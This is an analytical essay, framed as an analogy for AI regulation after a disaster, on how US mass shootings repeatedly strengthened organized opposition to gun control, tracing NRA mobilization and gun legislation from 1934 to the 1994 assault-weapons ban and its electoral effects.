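# How mass shootings strengthened organized opposition to gun control, and whether an AI disaster would do the same for AI

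## Why a shocking event is expected to change the law, and how opponents can gain from it

Americans have fought for more than a century over gun control, the laws that restrict who may buy, own or carry a firearm and which firearms they may have. The gun-control coalition is made up of advocacy groups, donors, victims' families and politicians who want stricter laws. The gun-rights coalition, which opposes them, includes groups, gun owners, firms and politicians, and its best-known member is the National Rifle Association (NRA). The fight is usually fiercest in the weeks after a mass shooting, when the public is paying attention and reformers expect to win. Reformers have often lost, and their opponents have sometimes gained members and money. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because many people expect a serious AI accident to lead to strict rules in much the same way.

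Background checks best show how a measure can have wide public support and still not become law after mass shootings. Federal law requires a search of official records before a licensed dealer sells a gun, but not before a private individual does. The political scientist Robert Spitzer puts private sales at about a quarter of all gun purchases (Spitzer (2024), in *The Politics of Gun Control*). "Universal" checks would cover these sales too. National polls show extensive support for expanding the checks. Yet in 2021, after attacks in Atlanta and Boulder, the researcher Christopher Poliquin wrote in The Conversation that Congress had declined to pass significant new gun laws after dozens of shootings. Congress passed a gun law the following year, the first in nearly thirty years, but it did not require a check on every private sale.

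### What counts as a mass shooting

The number of mass shootings depends heavily on the definition. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, by Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra, uses a strict one, under which someone must unlawfully kill four or more other people with a firearm in a single continuous incident, usually in a public place, and the killing must be unrelated to gangs, drugs, other crime or domestic conflict. By that definition, the United States had 169 mass shootings from 1989 to 2014, in which 940 people died.

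Over the same years, 856,897 Americans died from gunshots. More than half of these deaths were suicides, and about 40% were ordinary homicides. Mass shootings accounted for 0.11%. If lawmakers responded to gun deaths in proportion to their number, they would hardly respond to mass shootings. They respond because these shootings get attention, and political scientists have written a good deal about the effects of sudden attention.

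### Why reformers expect to win

The standard account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as three streams that run separately most of the time. The first is problems competing for officials' attention. The second is policies that someone has worked out and is waiting to propose. The third is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials take the national mood to be. When advocates manage to join the three, a policy window opens, a short period in which a usually blocked change in the law becomes possible.

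Problems often need a push to get noticed, and Kingdon called one kind of push a focusing event. He used the term loosely. In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined it more narrowly as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. A school shooting fits every part of this definition, as did the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. People who expect a shooting to change the law have cases like that one in mind, and their expectation is reasonable.

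Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events, though, because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often after experience with a problem has built up. Their example is school shootings, which capture attention but seldom change policy. On a bitterly contested issue, each side promotes its own account of what went wrong. Democrats tend to point to conditions that make violence likely, such as easy access to guns. Republicans more often blame the individual shooter, and many argue that an armed bystander could have stopped him. Both accounts get more airtime after a shooting, so attention alone does not favor reform.

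Attention also fades. In 1972, Anthony Downs described how the public discovers a problem with alarm, slowly realizes what solving it would require, and then gets bored. The law professor Josh Blackman applied a similar idea to guns. His *New Article* (2014), which summarizes a paper he co-wrote on "the shooting cycle", describes support for reform rising with the emotion of the tragedy, then falling back to its earlier level as opposition grows. This would explain a return to the status quo, but not why opponents should end up stronger than they started. Explaining that requires looking at how the push for reform affects them.

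### Why opponents organize

David Truman argued in 1951 that people form interest groups when an economic or political change disturbs their lives and makes them aware of what they have in common. The new group may then disturb other people. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) explains that, in Truman's theory, those people organize in turn, and the waves of organizing continue until things settle. With guns, a shooting disturbs parents, who push for a bill that disturbs gun owners. The gun owners' organized response is called counter-mobilization, which means action by people who expect to lose from a reform, set off by the push for it. The bill, or the prospect of one, triggers this response more than the deaths do.

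Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a shared interest does not by itself produce an organization, because people can benefit without contributing. If a gun control bill fails, a gun owner who stayed at home keeps his rifle just as surely as one who paid dues and wrote letters. Parents who want the bill are also tempted to leave the work to others. An organization therefore needs some other source of support. Walker surveyed 564 national associations in 1980 and 1981 and concluded that their origins and survival depended even more on money from outside the membership than on the tactics leaders used to attract and hold members. Groups that offered only a cause and had no income except from their supporters tended to be short-lived. A coalition that already has an office, a mailing list and a steady income on the day of a shooting therefore starts well ahead of one that must build them while the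 shooting is still in the news.

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996) argued that organized opposition to a movement appears when the movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some part of the population, and that population can find political allies. A mass shooting quickly makes gun control look more likely to succeed. Gun owners had allies in office, and by the late 1970s they were used to acting as a political group. Many people also saw a threat in gun bills that went beyond the text. In a 1996 survey cited in *Policy, Politics, and Paradox* (Goss 2004), 57% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that the government would use handgun registration to try to confiscate the guns.

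Goss thinks the early gun-control groups made this fear easier to spread. In the 1970s they sought strict, comprehensive, national laws because guns cross state lines and buyers find loopholes. She considers that reasoning sound but thinks the approach hurt them politically, because it let opponents portray moderate people as extremists. Her argument implies that the size of the reaction depends partly on what reformers ask for. The kind of policy also matters. Spitzer, borrowing from the political scientist Theodore Lowi, notes that rules that directly coerce individuals cause more controversy than policies that hand out benefits, and that rules touching on values cause the most.

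Spitzer describes a cycle of outrage, action and reaction. A sensational killing causes outrage, and gun-control supporters respond by pushing bills in Congress and the state legislatures. The gun-rights coalition, led by the NRA, then fights the bills. Spitzer writes that the usual result is "great fury but astonishingly little effect."

Spitzer does not claim that the cycle always ends the same way. Outrage helped produce New York's Sullivan law of 1911, after a man tried to murder the city's mayor, and the federal Gun Control Act of 1968, after the killings of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy. Opponents who fight a bill also don't always gain from it, and they can lose support. By Spitzer's account, the NRA's inflexibility was making it more enemies than friends by the end of the 1980s, and Congress passed new gun laws in 1993 and 1994.

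### Who makes gun law, and who can stop it

Congress and the fifty state legislatures both make gun law. Federal law licenses dealers, requires them to run background checks, regulates sales across state lines, bars some people (felons, for instance) from having guns, and bans a few weapons such as fully automatic ones. States can also require permits and waiting periods, extend background checks to private sales, decide who may carry a gun in public, and pass an assault-weapons ban, which outlaws selling or owning certain semiautomatic guns such as AR-15-style rifles. Most legislative activity is in the states, where legislators introduced 20,409 gun bills between 1990 and 2014 and enacted 3,199 of them, according to Poliquin and colleagues. State gun laws depend heavily on which party controls the legislature. In 2021, none of the 30 states with a Republican-controlled legislature had an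 assault-weapons ban.

A federal bill has to get past a series of veto points, stages of lawmaking at which a minority or a single body can stop it. A committee can decline to send it to the floor. Either chamber can vote it down. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the Senate approved a gun bill that then died in the House. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers. The Supreme Court can strike down both federal and state laws after they are enacted. On June 23, 2022, the day the Senate approved the new federal gun law, the Court voted 6–3 to overturn New York's century-old rules on who could get a permit to carry a pistol.

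The hardest stage for most gun bills is ending debate in the Senate, which takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill the other 59 support. *The Obama Presidency and Gun Policy* (Spitzer, 2023) describes how this rule defeated the Manchin–Toomey bill, a bipartisan proposal to extend background checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet. The Senate voted on it in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The vote was 54 to 46 in favor, six short of the 60 needed.

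Opponents can block reform by winning at any one of these stages. Finishing them all in four months is quick for Congress, but four months is a long time for the public to stay angry, so people who are still calling their senators in the fourth month have more influence than people who were angry only in the first week.

### The intensity gap

The side with majority support in polls can therefore send a senator fewer letters than its opponents do. The intensity gap is the difference between two sides in the share of their supporters who act on the issue by voting on it, writing to officials, joining a group or giving money. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that every adult takes a side. It shows how a shooting could move opinion toward reform and still leave reformers further behind in the number of people who act.

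| Invented example | Support reform | Share of supporters who act | Active supporters per 100 adults | Oppose reform | Share of opponents who act | Active opponents per 100 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shooting | 70% | 5% | 3.5 | 30% | 20% | 6.0 |
| Just after | 75% | 8% | 6.0 | 25% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Six months later | 72% | 5% | 3.6 | 28% | 26% | 7.3 |

Before the shooting, reform has more than twice as many supporters as opponents, but an opponent is four times as likely to act. Multiplying each side's share of adults by the share of them who act gives opponents a lead of 2.5 active people per 100 adults. Just after the shooting, both sides grow, but reformers grow faster and the lead shrinks to 1.5. This policy window is a real opportunity for reformers, because the two sides would have been level if 10% of supporters had acted instead of 8%.

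Six months later, the polls still favor reform slightly more than they did at the start, but the opponents' lead in active people has widened to 3.7 per 100 adults. Reformers gained 2.5 in the first weeks and kept 0.1, while opponents gained only 1.5 but kept nearly 1.3. If the two sides had swapped retention rates, with reformers keeping about 85% of their recruits and opponents about 4%, they would be nearly even, with reformers at 5.6 and opponents at 6.1. The initial gains are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of recruits each side keeps.

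There is evidence that real organizations differ in this way. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun-control groups and 29 gun-rights groups between 1945 and 2015, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after focusing events, but that the gun-rights side, which had more stable revenue, sustained its growth longer. Its financial advantages made it far less dependent on moments of high attention. Earlier theory had assumed that opposing movements were roughly symmetrical. The study measures organizations, so it cannot supply true values for the percentages in the table, but it supports the assumption the result depends on.

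### Hardening and breaking

A coalition hardens when an event leaves it with more members, money, unity or legal protection than before. It breaks when it loses members, allies or votes after the event and a reform it opposed passes as a result. In the invented example, the opponents have hardened because they grew from 6.0 active people to 7.3, even though fewer adults agree with them than at the start.

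A test of whether opposition hardened has to compare opponents' strength before the event with their strength well after it, because nearly every group's numbers look good at the peak of attention. Stopping a bill is not enough to show hardening, since a coalition can do that with the strength it already had. A jump in gun sales is also ambiguous, because a frightened first-time buyer may never join a group or write to a legislator. Some gains that come soon after a shooting also have other causes. The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2022 gave gun owners more legal protection within weeks of massacres in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, but the justices had heard the case the previous autumn.

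## 1934 to 1977: gun owners become a political group

The NRA built its office, magazine and network of clubs for target practice, long before mass shootings became a regular subject of politics. Two Civil War veterans, William Church and George Wingate, founded the association in 1871 because they thought American soldiers shot badly. New York State paid for its first range, and the federal government later gave its clubs hundreds of thousands of surplus guns. By 1977 its members cared enough about gun laws to remove their leaders for not fighting those laws hard enough.

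### The National Firearms Act of 1934

Gangsters with submachine guns committed notorious murders in the 1920s, including those of seven men in the St. Valentine's Day Massacre of 1929. In April 1934 Attorney General Homer Cummings asked Congress for a federal gun law. His bill (printed with the hearings in House Ways and Means Committee, *H.R. 9066*, 1934) covered pistols and revolvers as well as machine guns, silencers and sawed-off shotguns. Buyers would have had to supply fingerprints and a photograph, and sellers would have had to pay a tax on each transfer. According to Yeager's *Interwar Gun Control*, the proposed tax was $1 for a pistol and $200 for a machine gun, when a Thompson submachine gun cost $175. Cummings left out ordinary rifles and shotguns because he expected sportsmen to object.

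Karl Frederick, the NRA's president and an Olympic champion shooter, told the committee that he did not believe in "the general promiscuous toting of guns" and wanted it "sharply restricted." Writers often quote this testimony to show that the NRA once accepted gun control. One example is a book excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago public television station, which adds that the NRA did not object to the 1934 act.

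The hearings contradict that. Frederick argued that most gun regulation affected honest people rather than criminals, and he compared it to burning down a barn to get rid of the rats. Committee members had meanwhile received a stream of telegrams backing the NRA. Milton Reckord, another NRA officer, admitted that two days earlier he had wired rifle associations in practically every state and had probably asked them to contact the committee. When a congressman asked what he had told them about the NRA's recommendations, Reckord said he had told them nothing "except that the legislation is bad."

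At a later session, a supporter of the bill read out a letter in which the NRA asked every sportsman in America for "a personal letter or telegram." The NRA predicted that within a year of the bill's passage, every rifle and shotgun owner would be giving fingerprints for "the Federal rogues gallery." The bill did not cover ordinary rifles and shotguns, but the NRA warned that the Attorney General would add them later with a slight amendment.

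When Congress passed the act that June, it no longer covered pistols and revolvers. The Trace (2024) and Yeager both credit the NRA with their removal. This was a large concession, since one witness had told the committee that a thousand criminals used pistols for every one who used a machine gun.

Historians disagree about how sincere the NRA's moderation was. Adam Winkler's book *Gunfight* treats its support for some gun control as genuine, while Yeager considers it a front. Yeager's best evidence comes from 1938, when the NRA helped write a weak law on gun dealers and told its readers that passing it would kill the Attorney General's stronger bills. The two views are easier to reconcile if pistols are considered separately from gangsters' weapons. The NRA fought over the guns its members used, but according to Literary Hub's *Not-So-Good Guys with Guns*, an excerpt from a book by the gun-control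 campaigner Igor Volsky, Reckord offered to support any restriction on machine guns and sawed-off shotguns, however drastic.

In a 1938 Gallup poll, 79% of Americans favored registering all pistols and revolvers. But in the 1930s Congress already received far more letters and calls from NRA members than from supporters of gun control, as the political scientist Matthew Lacombe reported in Good Authority (2017).

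It is harder to say whether the 1934 fight made the NRA bigger. Yeager gives its membership as about 3,500 in the early 1920s, nearly 35,000 by the time of the hearings and about 50,000 just before the Second World War, so most of the growth came before the bill. The counts are also rough, since Volsky puts 1934 membership at about 80,000.

### The assassinations and the Gun Control Act of 1968

Congress passed no major gun law for the next thirty years, and the NRA went back to running shooting matches and safety courses. But its magazine, *American Rifleman*, kept warning about registration. A 1948 editorial quoted by Literary Hub described how Communist and Nazi forces had used registration lists to disarm citizens.

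In November 1963 Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy with a rifle he had bought by mail for $19.95 through an advertisement in *American Rifleman*. Bills to restrict mail-order guns followed, and for several years the NRA successfully urged its members to oppose them. In the spring of 1968, assassins killed Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy. Congress banned the interstate sale of handguns that June and later extended the ban to rifles and shotguns. It also barred most felons from buying guns.

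Race affected who supported these laws. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, favored gun control at first because he worried about the heavily armed Black Panthers, according to *How gun rights radicals took over the NRA*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Illawarra Mercury. Chicago's mayor, Richard Daley, complained that nonwhite residents were buying guns "right and left."

Franklin Orth, the NRA's top officer, wrote in *American Rifleman* that the 1968 law was one "the sportsmen of America can live with." The gun-rights coalition had split, and the NRA, its leading organization, accepted the law. Some NRA members objected, and over the next nine years they came to see their own leaders as the problem.

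### The Cincinnati revolt

Those leaders wanted to take the NRA out of politics. They planned to move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado and to build a large outdoor center in New Mexico. The Firearms Coalition's *The Cincinnati Revolt* (2017), written from the rebels' side, puts the cost of the center at $30 million, ten times the NRA's 1975 budget. A fundraising consultant concluded that members could never pay for the center and that big foundations disliked the NRA's image. The consultant recommended that the NRA leave politics and put more effort into conservation.

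Someone leaked the consultant's report. The gun magazine editor Neal Knox and about fifteen others spent months organizing by telephone and mail. The NRA was chartered under New York law, and two lawyers in the group noticed that this law gave real power to members who attended the annual meeting.

About 1,100 voting members did so in Cincinnati on May 21, 1977, according to American Rifleman's *Cincinnati ’77* (2019). The rebels wore orange hunting caps and coordinated by walkie-talkie. They suspected the leadership of turning off the air conditioning to make them go home. By about 3:30 the next morning, they had removed the top officers and won members the right to elect the executive vice president, who ran the organization. They elected Harlon Carter, former head of the NRA's lobbying arm. Sources disagree about how he had recently left the staff. He retired according to *American Rifleman*,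 resigned according to *The NRA Goes to War With Itself*, and was fired according to Volsky.

Carter summed up his policy in a letter to members as "no compromise. No gun legislation." Membership then doubled, according to the Firearms Coalition, or tripled over the next few years, according to the Illawarra Mercury. In 1986 Congress passed a law that eased interstate gun sales and prohibited a federal database of gun owners, but also tightened the rules on machine guns.

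Opposition to gun control hardened in 1977, nine years after the killings of 1968. It took a new law, the prospect of more laws, and leaders who seemed ready to give up.

### Lacombe's study of the editorials

The rebels could count on members who already saw gun ownership as a political cause. Lacombe has made the most detailed attempt to explain where that attitude came from, for which he collected issues of *American Rifleman* published from 1930 to 2008.

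Lacombe started with the magazine's 872 staff editorials. According to *Coding Rules and Examples*, the technical appendix to his book *Firepower*, he used topic modeling, which sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together, and kept the 422 editorials in which gun control took up at least two-thirds of the content. He also gathered more than 3,200 letters about guns from the same years of the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* and the *Arizona Republic*.

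He then read the documents and classified an editorial as using identity language if it described gun owners with positive words or supporters of gun control with negative ones. Insults aimed at criminals did not count. He also recorded whether each document discussed a law in terms of gun owners' values and way of life. For example, he counted an editorial arguing that a bill would leave people unable to protect their families, but not one arguing only that the bill would not reduce crime. For editorials, he also noted whether the text portrayed gun owners as under threat and whether it asked readers to do something. A research assistant independently coded 356 of the documents and agreed with him 86% of the time.

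*The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners*, a paper from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, reports that about 80% of the editorials promoted a group identity. They called gun owners "law-abiding," "peaceable" and "patriotic," and called their opponents "fanatic," "hysterical" and "Communist." The table combines these findings with Lacombe's results from Good Authority.

| Feature | NRA editorials | Letters against gun control | Letters for gun control |
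|---|---|---|---|
| Identity language | About 80% | Nearly two-thirds | Far fewer than half |
| Law discussed in terms of the group's or writer's identity | Nearly three-quarters | Most | Fewer than a quarter |
| Gun owners shown as under threat | About two-thirds | Not coded | Not coded |

The letters against gun control used much of the same vocabulary as the editorials. As the editorials' themes changed over the decades, the letters changed too. Words of praise generally appeared in the magazine before they appeared in the newspapers, as one would expect if readers were learning the language from the NRA.

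Lacombe defines identity arguments fairly broadly, including claims about self-defense and confiscation that a gun owner might make without feeling part of a group. Letter writers are also unusually motivated, and newspapers choose which letters to print. But the same newspapers chose letters from both sides, so their choices do not easily explain why one side used identity arguments so much more.

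### How identity framing works

Identity framing presents a policy as an attack on a kind of person instead of a rule about an object. It usually has four parts. Columbia Journalism Review's *What can we learn from decades of NRA editorials?* (2018) describes a July 2002 editorial that contains all four, in which the NRA's Wayne LaPierre opposed a bipartisan Senate proposal to extend background checks to private sales at gun shows.

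He begins by praising gun buyers as "peaceable Americans" engaged in "innocent, honest commerce," a description most readers would gladly apply to themselves. He then turns to the "anti-gun rights crowd," whom he calls "our enemies." A reader who might have found the proposal reasonable now has to side with those enemies to support it.

Next, LaPierre presents the bill as an attack on everyone in the group. He writes that it "will ultimately touch every one of us," although many readers would never sell a gun at a show. Finally, he asks readers to "write, call or email" their senators and representatives and tell them, "No gun control."

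The NRA used the same structure in its 1934 mailings. It praised honest sportsmen, accused the Attorney General of planning to widen the law by stealth, warned of fingerprinting for every rifle owner, and asked readers to send a letter or telegram.

Threat seems to be the part of the NRA's editorials most closely tied to calls for action. Lacombe's *Coding Rules and Examples* includes a statistical model in which editorials that showed gun owners under threat had about seven times the odds of asking readers to act, after accounting for identity language and discussion of policy. For an editorial with both of those, the model implies that adding a threat raised the chance of a call to action from about 13% to 51%. Identity language had no clear relationship with calls to action once threat was in the model. These figures measure what the NRA asked for, not how many readers did it. They help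 explain why a mass shooting is useful to a group that recruits this way. The bills that follow give the group a credible threat to point to.

### Clubs, training and the magazine

Occasional appeals from the NRA would probably have had less effect on people with no other connection to it. Members dealt with the NRA mostly through activities they enjoyed. It began youth programs in 1903, and by 1931 it had more than 800 junior clubs with 38,788 members, according to Yeager. Lacombe wrote in 2017 that more than a million people a year took part in its firearms programs. Participants learned to shoot and heard the NRA's ideas about what kind of person a gun owner is.

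This arrangement helped with the problem Olson identified, that people can benefit from a cause without contributing to it. Members who joined for the magazine and the rifle range paid dues whether or not Congress was considering a gun bill. When a bill appeared, the NRA could reach those members within days, as Reckord did in 1934.

Politics could stay in the background for shooters for years. Literary Hub's *Once Upon a Time, the NRA Stood Up to the Gun Industry* reprints an appeal that encouraged shooters to use their influence in local elections but warned them against splitting a good rifle club over "a bum political argument." In a club newsletter from the NRA (2024), one shooter recalls knowing nothing about the Second Amendment as a child and credits early practice with a BB gun and a .22 rifle for later coming to believe in it.

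Surveys also link this social life to political action. Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild (2019), in *Gun Ownership as a Social Identity*, used an original online survey and a Pew Research Center survey of gun owners to measure how far people saw owning guns as part of who they were. Contact with the NRA and participation in gun-related social activities both predicted a stronger identity. People with a stronger identity were more likely to oppose gun regulation, consider the issue important and be willing to act on it. These relationships held independently of whether someone owned a gun.

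So two people who own the same rifle may respond very differently to a gun bill. The survey cannot establish whether the identity came before or after involvement with the NRA and shooting ranges. Contact with the NRA probably strengthens the identity, and people who already feel strongly about guns are probably also more likely to join the NRA and spend weekends shooting.

### Why gun control had no equal movement

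The gun-control coalition had little to compare with this. In *Disarmed*, Goss (2010) asks why Americans never built a true national movement for gun control when large majorities supported stricter laws and about 30,000 people a year died from gunshots. She attributes this partly to the early groups' choice to pursue sweeping national laws and partly to what the groups could offer their supporters.

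In the Scholars Strategy Network policy brief *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, Goss points out that the NRA and its allies attracted millions of dues-paying members with glossy magazines, sports facilities and chances to socialize. Gun-control groups offered no such benefits. They relied on a few highly committed leaders with followers in the tens of thousands, which left them poorly placed to use public concern after a shooting. Goss wrote after the Sandy Hook massacre that "one massacre after another will not be enough" without sustained organizing among women, faith leaders and police officers.

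Patrick, a scholar of the NRA's success quoted in Gun Culture 2.0 (2015), makes the same point more harshly, describing gun-control groups as "professionally administered vertical bureaucracies" whose supporters had few connections with one another. The letters in Lacombe's study fit this description. People who wrote in favor of gun control rarely mentioned belonging to a community of supporters, and when they used identity language, they usually did so to cast the NRA as a villain.

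Goss attributes less influence to the NRA than many of its critics do. The NRA's strength matters, but she thinks gun control would have needed a movement of its own in any case. But even better organizing might not have given supporters the kind of shared identity gun owners have. A gun owner has a hobby, equipment and friends who share it, and few people have an equivalent way of life built around supporting background checks. Lacombe doubts that gun-control groups can create a new identity and suggests they appeal instead to identities people already have, as groups of mothers have done.

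### Did the NRA create the identity?

Lacombe argues that the NRA cultivated the gun-owner identity and then put it to political use. David Yamane, a sociologist who studies American gun culture, largely agrees in Gun Culture 2.0's *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association*. He says he often uses phrases such as "law-abiding gun owner" himself, but he accepts Lacombe's observation that most of the words used to praise gun owners have no inherent connection with guns, since criminals own guns too. People had to learn the association. Yamane has also argued that a person can own a gun without taking on the gun-owner identity.

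Some of his readers disagreed in the comments. One suspected that the attacks on gun ownership had created the group by forcing owners to "circle the wagons," and predicted that drivers would do the same if environmentalists tried to take away their cars. Another thought the NRA would have been content to hold rifle matches if nobody had pushed for gun control. Their explanation resembles David Truman's account of how interest groups form, and the 1934 campaign gives it some support, since the NRA was responding to a bill it had not asked for.

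The ideas are older than the editorials Lacombe studied. Some scholars trace them to the military institutions of the early republic, which treated bearing arms as a sign of good citizenship and reserved that honor largely for white men. The NRA came out of the nineteenth-century military establishment and continued to promote the ideal after the government had given it up. Lacombe acknowledges that the NRA borrowed themes from rural life and military service, but credits it with combining them and spreading them to a mass membership.

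The timing of the editorials and letters suggests that the NRA taught many gun owners how to talk about themselves. It is weaker evidence that the NRA invented their group identity, because Lacombe's series starts in 1930, when the NRA was already almost sixty years old. In the Cincinnati revolt, members removed the leadership for being too moderate, which they would hardly have done if it had simply manufactured their opinions. By then the identity no longer depended on the leadership, although the rebels had read the magazine's warnings for years. Case Western Reserve University's *Political Science’s Matthew Lacombe talks about National Rifle Association’s annual convention* quotes Lacombe making a similar point to the Associated Press. He said that gun owners who see politics through their identity as gun owners would still exist if the NRA closed tomorrow.

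### Gun owners' own case

Many gun owners would say they organize mainly because other people blame them for crimes they did not commit. The argument is at least as old as New York's Sullivan law. In 1911 the NRA's magazine complained that such laws had the effect of "arming the bad man and disarming the good one." In 1934 sportsmen wrote to Congress that the government was putting hunting at risk just because the bank robber John Dillinger had shot a few sheriffs. One commenter on Yamane's blog wrote that very few people are violent criminals and that law-abiding gun owners see themselves as the opposite of violent criminals.

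Nearly all gun owners will never shoot anyone. A registration rule takes time, money and some privacy from these owners without preventing any crime, since they would not have committed one. They can rationally resent this and suspect that one rule will lead to another. The 1934 bill required a law-abiding pistol buyer to hand over fingerprints and a photograph, which people at the time associated with arrest.

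Frederick had suggested limiting the law to people already convicted of violent crimes. J. Weston Allen, who chaired the National Anti-Crime Commission, gave the House committee the main reply in 1934. He cited the Millens, who were then on trial for murder in Massachusetts after a series of robberies. Police had found them armed in New York, but neither had a criminal record, so Frederick's version of the law would have missed them. A registration law might have caught them with illegal guns, but it would also have applied to every other pistol owner, and those owners were sending the telegrams.

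## 1989 to 2005: from the Stockton shooting to Columbine and after

The NRA suffered a serious defeat in California in 1989, despite Harlon Carter's no-compromise policy. On January 17, Patrick Purdy walked onto the playground of Cleveland Elementary School in Stockton during recess with a Chinese-made AK-47-style rifle. He fired more than 100 times in about three minutes, killed five children aged six to nine, wounded about thirty other people and shot himself. Purdy had a criminal history but had bought the rifle legally in Oregon, according to Stocktonia (2025), a local news site.

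### Stockton and the first assault-weapons ban

California enacted the country's first assault-weapons ban in May, less than five months later. The law covered about 60 named guns, and people who already owned one could keep it if they registered it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Votes Compromise on Assault Weapons Ban*. The NRA had more than 500,000 members in the state and organized them to write and telephone their legislators. The Los Angeles Times' *Governor Signs Gun Law Legalizing First Ban on Assault Weapons* called the law a major defeat for the NRA.

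The NRA lost in California that spring partly because some of its usual allies supported the ban. Top law enforcement officials wanted it, and so did the Republican governor, George Deukmejian, although most Republican legislators opposed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Governor Signs Assault Weapon Legislation* credits Deukmejian's support with helping the bill pass. Colt, which made the AR-15, even suspended civilian sales of the rifle for a year, according to CNN (2017). The ban would probably not have passed without the shooting, according to California Local.

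The ban also increased gun sales. One shop in Buena Park went from about one call a week about semiautomatic rifles to about 100, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Calls to Ban Assault Weapons Spur Sales of Guns in County*. California still has the law, though federal judges ruled against it in 2021 and 2023 and the state appealed. On December 2, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard a case about a ban in Cook County, Illinois, according to NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm.

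### Killeen and the argument for carrying guns

On October 16, 1991, a man drove a pickup truck into a Luby's cafeteria in Killeen, Texas, and shot 23 people dead. Suzanna Hupp was having lunch there with her parents. The Texas Tribune's *A gun and a prayer* (2022) recounts that her father ran at the gunman unarmed and was killed. Hupp escaped through a window, but her mother stayed with her husband and was killed too.

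In her Senate testimony, Hupp (2021) recalled that an assistant district attorney had once persuaded her to carry her revolver in her purse, even though doing so was illegal in Texas. On the day of the shooting, she had left it in the car because of that law. She later told lawmakers that being angry at the gunman would be like being angry at a rabid dog. According to KXXV, a Texas television station, she said she was "mad at my legislators" for taking away her means of defending her family.

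Congress was considering a crime bill that week that would have banned 13 semiautomatic guns and some large magazines, including one of the killer's. The day after the shooting, the House voted 247 to 177 to remove the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *THE HOUSE : Gun Control* shows members on both sides citing Killeen. Chet Edwards, the district's congressman, said Congress had to face "the real world of crazed individuals," while Bill Brewster of Oklahoma defended the right to carry arms against people like the killer.

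Texas passed a concealed-carry law in 1995, and Hupp won a seat in the state legislature the next year. Killeen alone does not explain the law. The Texas Senate had passed a carry bill before the shooting, according to the Dallas Observer (2022). Governor Ann Richards vetoed a carry bill in 1993, and the law passed only after George W. Bush defeated her. But the sociologist Gregg Lee Carter, quoted in the Observer, considers Hupp a key figure. He points out that each side rarely has both an event that clearly supports its argument and a survivor who can explain it in personal terms.

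Nobody can know whether Hupp would have hit the gunman in a crowded restaurant. Her story was persuasive anyway, because she could blame a specific law and wanted a restriction removed, whereas the usual demand after a shooting was to add one. She also fit the identity framing in the NRA's editorials almost perfectly, as an honest gun owner whom the law had disarmed.

### The Brady Act and the federal ban

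The gun-control coalition then won twice in Congress. On November 30, 1993, President Clinton signed the Brady Act, named for Jim Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman had badly wounded while trying to kill Reagan in 1981. The act made people buying handguns from dealers wait five days and undergo a background check. Brady's wife, Sarah, had worked for gun control since the mid-1980s, according to the Belfer Center's *Bringing Sanity to America's Gun Laws* (2003).

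The federal assault-weapons ban also took years. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio introduced a bill after Stockton. In 1993 a gunman killed eight people at 101 California Street, a San Francisco office building. Senator Dianne Feinstein then took up the effort to pass a ban, and she later called that shooting "the tipping point for me," Michigan Public (2019) reports. In May 1994 the House approved a ban 216 to 214, with the Republican leader, Bob Michel, voting for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Vote on Guns Gives Clinton Needed Boost* treated the result as a success for the president.

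The ban was part of a large crime bill, which nearly failed in August when 58 Democrats helped block it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Clinton signed a revised version in September. To get the votes, sponsors had agreed that owners could keep the guns they already had and that the ban would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. The expiration date mattered a great deal later, because opponents could end the ban in 2004 by blocking a renewal bill at any of the usual veto points, without having to pass a repeal.

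Tom Foley, the Speaker of the House, privately warned Clinton that there would be "blood on the floor" in the 1994 election, though he said voters would see by 1996 that nobody was coming for their guns. The NRA had supported Foley for most of his thirty years in Congress. In June 1994, a former airman killed four people with a military-style rifle at Fairchild Air Force Base, in Foley's district in eastern Washington. Foley then came out for the ban. The NRA withdrew its endorsement, and the actor Charlton Heston campaigned for his opponent.

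A poll about a month after the crime bill passed found that two-thirds of voters in Foley's district approved of the ban, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why does Congress struggle with passing an assault-weapons ban?*. Foley lost in November by fewer than 4,000 votes. A few thousand gun owners who would normally have voted for him could have decided the result, even though most voters approved of the ban.

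### How many seats did guns cost the Democrats?

Republicans took both chambers of Congress that November, winning the House for the first time in forty years. In January 1995, Clinton said that 20 members had lost their seats because of the ban and that the NRA was the reason Republicans controlled the House. In 2010 he put the number at about 15, according to Fox News' *Clinton once again credits NRA for 1994 midterm defeats* (2010).

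The usual evidence that the gun ban hurt Democrats is the number who voted for the bill and lost, at least 20 according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Clinton Gun Ban Both Cause, Victim Of Dems' Loss Of Power* (2004). But most Democrats voted for the bill, so many of those who lost in a very bad year for the party were bound to be supporters. Jolene Unsoeld of Washington and Larry LaRocco of Idaho voted against the ban and lost anyway.

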